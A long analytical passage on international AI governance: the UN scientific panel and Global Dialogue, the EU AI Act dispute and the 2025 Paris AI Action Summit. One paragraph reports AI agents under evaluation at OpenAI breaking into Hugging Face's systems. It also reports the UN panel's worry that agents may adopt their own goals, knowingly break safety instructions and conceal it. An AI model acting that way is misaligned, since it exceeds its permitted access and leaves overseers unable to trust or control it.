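China and most African countries have never belonged to GPAI, but all are members of the United Nations, whose General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The Compact is not a treaty either. Its main decisions on AI were to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments also promised to help developing countries build skills and computing capacity. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Summit* compares the panel and the Dialogue to a royal commission, set up to study a problem instead of solving it, but grants that they sustain "a shaky consensus" on the need to act.

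The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) set the rules for both bodies and excluded military AI from their work. The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. The panel must publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can present the evidence on a measure but cannot tell governments to adopt it. It can also publish briefs on particular subjects.

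The UN's AI panel is much closer than GPAI to what Canada and France proposed in 2018. Unlike the IPCC's findings, the panel's do not need government approval. This lets the experts work faster and write more bluntly, but it also makes it easier for governments to disown conclusions they never accepted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

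In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. European governments, China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quotes an American diplomat who called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". The American objection matters because most of the leading AI companies are American, and the panel cannot compel any of them to give it information.

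The panel met for the first time in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. In September it published its first brief, on loss of control, a danger that Verdier had ranked well below monopoly. The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but the panel worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they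 did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty was no reason to assume these systems will stay controllable.

The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Participants hear the panel's report but do not adopt rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and counts of the participants range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists recurring themes including human rights, wider access to AI, and investment in developing countries' computing power and skills.

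EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares governments' written statements and finds that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked international human rights law, whereas Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. It identifies universal access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments. At a meeting straight after the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, civil-society groups and others asked for more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

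The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments and trying to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact, when the Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

In its 2025 briefing, France's Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères called for close dialogue among states, researchers, companies, creators and civil society, and for governance built around existing bodies such as GPAI and the UN. After leaving office, Verdier wrote for the Open Government Partnership that a democratic response to AI can only come from close dialogue of this kind. Companies know things about their systems that governments do not, which is a good reason to include them. But open meetings favour those who can afford to send people, and a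 multi-stakeholder forum cannot promise poor countries the equal weight they have in a General Assembly vote. The United Nations reported that Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China in the debate on the panel, asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

Verdier's role in the UN's work on AI is hard to establish. He led French delegations in UN negotiations on cybersecurity in 2019. He also coordinated French positions on AI, but according to the ministry's briefing, a different directorate instructs the diplomats who negotiate at the UN. Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy for AI, represented France when it co-chaired a separate AI governance meeting in Geneva in July 2025 (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*).

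### A consortium that pools resources

France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded the European consortium for digital commons in late 2025, with its seat in Paris. France had promoted the idea during its presidency of the EU Council in 2022, with Verdier's support. Members contribute money and staff instead of signing a statement of principles. The consortium helps developers of shared digital tools find funding and expertise, and helps administrations in different countries work on the same free software. It uses a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for groups of at least three member states that want to run a digital project together, and has its own legal personality, so it can hire people, sign contracts and receive grants.

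This sort of promise is easy to check, because a member has either paid its share or not. The weakness is the small amount of money involved. The budget is a few million euros, while French ministries spend roughly 2 billion euros a year on software licences.

### Whether voluntary texts lead to binding ones

The main objection to France's method is that voluntary texts bind nobody. Twitter supported the Christchurch Call in 2019 and had also joined a voluntary EU code against disinformation. In May 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, it left the EU code without any penalty. The Digital Services Act, however, is binding, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, 120 million euros for breaking the act's transparency rules.

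In 2024 Verdier argued that governments should reach agreement before they "look for treaties." He thought they were still identifying concepts they could agree on, and he saw a first consensus on four points: no one should use AI in ways contrary to human rights, the technology should serve its users' interests, developers should prove that they have taken precautions against bias, and experts should be able to audit the models.

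Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists a binding Council of Europe convention among the international agreements of 2024. The preparatory committee first met in November 2019, and Verdier led the French foreign ministry's thinking on its work. The convention shows that years of discussion can end in a treaty. But governments prepared it within an established organisation, without inviting companies to sign voluntarily, and each state has considerable freedom in how it applies the rules to private companies.

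The Christchurch Call may have made it easier to pass a 2021 EU law that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an order, but the law did not originate with the call. The European Commission had proposed it in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack.

By June 2026 Verdier's own verdict was harsher. In an essay for the Open Government Partnership, he granted that governments had agreed on broad principles, the first stage of his 2024 plan, but wrote that their efforts "have done almost nothing to alter Silicon Valley's trajectory" and that AI still had no structured international governance. In the same essay he wrote proudly of France's record, from the Paris Call to the Pall Mall Process, a Franco-British initiative of 2024 on commercial hacking tools. He did not say that his criticism applied to these initiatives too, but it seems to.

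Verdier now argues that principles need the support of infrastructure, institutions and practical cooperation, and that the people AI affects should take part in decisions about it. He points to Colombia, where civil society and academics are drafting an AI bill, and to the Dominican Republic, where officials are writing a code of ethics with outside groups. Such efforts can improve how a government uses AI, but they give it little power over companies in California. The commons consortium could at least reduce how much governments buy from those companies if its members gave it far more than a few million euros.

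## French positions on AI regulation and the Paris summit of 2025

France opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in 2023. At the Paris summit of February 2025, it steered international talks on AI away from safety and towards investment and access. Verdier led one of the summit's five tracks, but press accounts of the 2023 dispute do not mention him.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

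By autumn 2023, the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission were negotiating the final wording of the EU's AI Act. The Commission had drafted the Act in 2021 around particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. ChatGPT did not fit this design well, because the model behind it could serve thousands of uses. Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed some duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

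France objected first, and Germany and Italy joined it. By 10 November the whole AI Act was at risk, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, which a Parliament official described to Euractiv as "a declaration of war". According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the paper proposed that developers follow a code of conduct and publish a data sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines. Breaking the code would carry no penalty at first, and governments could introduce penalties only after repeated breaches.

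The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. The same model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone out of a job, so they wanted the legal duties to fall on whoever supplies or runs the recruitment tool. This approach makes sense for faults in the use but works badly for faults in the model, because a small firm that builds a tool on someone else's model usually cannot see the data the model was trained on. Under the joint paper, the small firm would have carried most of the legal risk.

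The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their own AI companies. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded the French company, Mistral, in spring 2023. Its early backers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. Mistral had released its first model with open weights, and its supporters argued that heavy obligations would hurt a small company that gives its models away far more than they would hurt Google. That argument weakened in February 2024, when Mistral launched its strongest model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

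France also had a wider motive, according to Pouget (2024) in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. A government-appointed commission on AI suspected that talk of catastrophic risk was helping to justify rules that only the dominant American companies could afford. It objected, for example, to an American order that made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow down and spy on competitors, although Pouget notes that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies.

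Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act on 8 December 2023, keeping two tiers of binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Every developer of such a model must document it for regulators and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it for dangers, reduce any that are found, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

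Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the technical documentation. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The code of conduct remains in a weaker role, as a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with duties that apply whether or not they follow it. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, and Mistral signed it.

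These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* notes that the EU's AI Office and national authorities now oversee enforceable rules. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The three governments had wanted the law to cover uses and leave models to a code of conduct, which is almost the reverse of the current situation.

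Agence Europe and Euractiv describe the joint paper as the work of governments and do not name Verdier. In May 2024, after the deal, he expressed a preference for few new laws on AI. This is close to the French position but does not show that he took part in the negotiations. His office was also weak on European legislation, and in 2025 Renaissance Numérique was still recommending that it create a post to follow such legislation.

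### Five tracks and an unpublished review

The AI Action Summit, the third in a series, took place at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Britain had gathered about thirty governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and sixteen companies had promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of the Paris summit. She had co-chaired the commission on AI and had once run GSMA, the association of mobile operators. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the aims of the five envoys who worked under her.

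| Track | Envoy | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for shared data and open models |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Better measurement of AI's effects on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | AI in more languages and sectors, with respect for copyright |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Open technical tools and common safety standards |
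| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A shared framework that coordinates existing initiatives |

The press kit calls the world's AI governance "piecemeal". It says that companies face strict demands on paper but few competent institutions can check what they do, and that small firms struggle with rules that change from region to region. It also says that seven countries take part in all the major international initiatives and 119 take part in none. The second figure is better evidence for the French view, because one of the initiatives is run by the G7 and so no more than seven countries could have belonged to all of them.

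Verdier ran his working group with Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry. Over seven months, it brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil-society groups. Singh and Verdier reported in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the members had mapped the subjects that governance should cover. The members added linguistic diversity, market structure and access to AI resources to familiar principles such as transparency and safety. They also agreed that public infrastructure, open standards and skills matter as much as formal commitments, as Verdier had long argued. The group counted codes of conduct and shared good practice as forms of governance, even without regulation.

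The group then reviewed the work of existing organisations, relying on the organisations' own accounts. Singh and Verdier did not publish the review, because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify it. They gave it to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the diplomats working on the UN's Global Digital Compact. Their caution is understandable, but a public version marked as unverified would have been useful to governments that belong to none of these initiatives. Few of those governments can have been among the 29 states represented. Singh and Verdier also admitted that talks on making national standards compatible had been inconclusive. They thought the world clearly needed a designed system of AI governance, but the group had not properly debated the question.

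The organisers consulted widely. According to the press kit, the five groups had more than 700 participants, five meetings with civil society drew over 500 organisations, and a public consultation received several thousand contributions. The summit's outcome reflected some of this input. The summit backed an observatory on AI's energy use, and Nick Moës of The Future Society, which had helped to run the consultation, told Transformer's *Leaked* that this matched what people had asked for.

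### The declaration and the two refusals

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civilian uses of AI. Its priorities include wider access, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. It contains few concrete commitments:

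- nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI;
- the signatories welcomed the energy observatory, which the International Energy Agency runs;
- they backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work;
- they reaffirmed their commitment to create the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI.

On safety, the text praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises further work on transparency and information integrity. It does not mention existential risk or loss of control.

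CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61 signatories to the summit's closing declaration, compared with 29 at Bletchley. The published list names 57 states, as well as organisations such as the OECD and the company Hugging Face. China, India, Japan and Canada signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. Some observers suspected that Britain wanted to please the United States, which Downing Street denied. Britain did sign the summit's separate texts on sustainable AI and cybersecurity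 (Irish Examiner, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*). The complaint about governance was fair, because the declaration's passage on it repeats promises already made at the UN and asks governments to avoid duplication, but sets no deadline and assigns no tasks. Global governance was Verdier's subject, although the published record does not show who drafted the passage.

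The American objections were almost the opposite. CSIS reports that the US government disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech, Vice-President J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Washington may also have tried to shape the declaration before rejecting it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that, according to *The Times*, the Americans demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections, though it may have taken them from the same report. The published declaration refers repeatedly to the UN and to sustainability, so if Washington made these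 demands, it failed on two of them.

The final text omitted existential risk. A draft had leaked the week before, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says that the final text was identical to it, so a late American demand cannot explain the omission. An earlier demand could, but the French organisers had reasons of their own. Bouverot had told an interviewer that there was no evidence that AI systems might escape human control, and her agenda did not include the possibility either.

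### The money

In his speech closing the first day, Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment, French and foreign (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025)). Much of it was for data centres, which France can supply with nuclear electricity. He told investors that the sum matched recent American announcements relative to the size of the two countries. The largest of those announcements was Stargate, OpenAI's 500-billion-dollar data-centre project. The two figures are similar per head, but the French one is the total of everything announced for France, while Stargate is a single project. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst Wildeford also noted that nobody had said how many years the spending would take.

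The money does less for digital sovereignty than one might expect from the total. A foreign-owned data centre near Paris is subject to French law and creates work for French suppliers, but its owners decide who may use it, and it will probably run on American chips. Macron partly recognised the problem when he urged European companies to buy European AI.

Current AI, the foundation that grew out of Tisné's track, is much closer to what Verdier had been asking for. It began with 400 million dollars, about a third of one per cent of the investment Macron announced, and aims to raise 2.5 billion over five years. Bouverot had expected governments to provide half the money, with companies and philanthropists sharing the rest.

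Current AI has since offered grants for community-built tools, open data and work on accountability. Individual awards have generally ranged from tens of thousands to a few million dollars, according to Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities. Awards of that size can fund a speech dataset in a neglected language or a small open-source team for some years, but not a model that competes with the strongest American ones. Granted AI still lists the launch figure of 400 million beside the 2.5-billion goal, so there is no sign yet that the foundation is close to its target.

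### Safety in the back room

Researchers and writers concerned with AI safety thought France had wasted the summit. Governments at Bletchley had commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarised the evidence on AI's risks. About thirty countries, including France, backed the report, which appeared days before the Paris summit. But Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room. Companies and researchers presented safety work in hotels around the city.

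The press kit had said that the summit would take stock of the promises companies made in Seoul. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the programme left them out. This was a missed chance, because several companies, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, had just published their frameworks, and governments could have compared them in public. Mistral had made the same promise in Seoul, but Wildeford complained that it had published nothing and that nobody seemed to care.

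The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, went further and described the event as coordination against AI safety. He accused the French government of repeating Mistral's talking points, and Transformer likewise pointed to Cédric O's links with both the government and the company. Officials did promote Mistral, but that does not prove that the company set the agenda. The French had other reasons to prefer a summit about investment, and they had expressed suspicion of the Bletchley agenda in the commission's report a year earlier. Mowshowitz also blamed Washington, and called the position Vance took in his speech "madness".

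Bouverot defended the change of emphasis, saying "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", as quoted in The News' *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*. In her opening address, she asked delegates to move from science fiction to real applications, according to techUK's *AI Action Summit*. Safety was still one of her five tracks, and Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, worked on it with more than twenty states and some thirty companies. The organisers also planned an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would rehearse cyberattacks involving AI.

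Others were glad to see existential risk leave the agenda. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, called it a distraction from risks that he considers real, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons. But the declaration also leaves out most of these risks, mentioning neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks. An essay on eTrade for all, a portal on digital trade, praised the summit for bringing clarity to the global debate and ending Bletchley's focus on risk.

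Bouverot's statement that there was no evidence of loss of control is harder to defend now than when she made it. Bengio's report was already discussing the danger at the time, and the OpenAI break-in of 2026 led the UN's scientific panel to devote its first brief to loss of control. Governments could have prepared for such incidents in Paris, for instance by agreeing how companies should report them, without accepting any prediction of human extinction.

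### Who gained from the summit

AlgorithmWatch, a group based in Berlin and Zurich that studies automated decisions, criticised the summit on different grounds. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that most of the announcements reflected Silicon Valley's belief that bigger is better, with nuclear power as the answer to any worry about energy. They welcomed Current AI but would not join the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI, because its members accept no enforceable obligations. After leaving office, Verdier also criticised the race to build gigantic models, although the summit he had helped to prepare was best known for funding meant to keep France in that race.

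Mozilla, which has campaigned for open-source AI since before the Bletchley summit, was pleased that governments in Paris treated openness as an opportunity. The declaration supports open models, but only "in compliance with countries frameworks", which allows any government to restrict them. In an article on Mozilla's assessment, Sandle (2025) observed that AI's role in strengthening the biggest technology companies had received little attention.

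Mike Bracken, a British consultant who works on digital government, offered the best defence of the French. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, he argued that summits matter when they leave behind institutions and money, and that Current AI and the sustainability coalition were worth far more than the declaration. By this standard Current AI is a real achievement, and even Wildeford, otherwise a severe critic, welcomed it. The coalition is a weaker example because it cannot compel its members to act. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute also saw promise in both projects, but pointed out that the summit had created no way to hold companies accountable for harm.

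Critics mainly targeted Macron, Bouverot, Vance and Mistral. Hardly any of the criticism concerned Verdier, who was less visible because he ran one of the five tracks and it produced a short statement. The fair complaint about his track is that seven months of meetings produced no proposal that governments could accept or reject.

### From Paris to New Delhi

CSIS reported that some European officials left Paris wondering whether to call for an end to the summits and rely on the UN and GPAI instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a separate process for the most advanced models because he thought a summit that covered every topic would achieve little on any of them. Campos and Touzet wanted to keep the summits but divide them into two tracks, one for these models and the other for public benefit.

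India, which Narendra Modi had already announced as the next host, stayed closer to the French model. It again left "safety" out of the title, calling its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit, and invited a broad range of countries to discuss development and access as well as risk. GPAI's ministers met alongside the summit, as they had in Paris. This time the United States and Britain endorsed the leaders' declaration.
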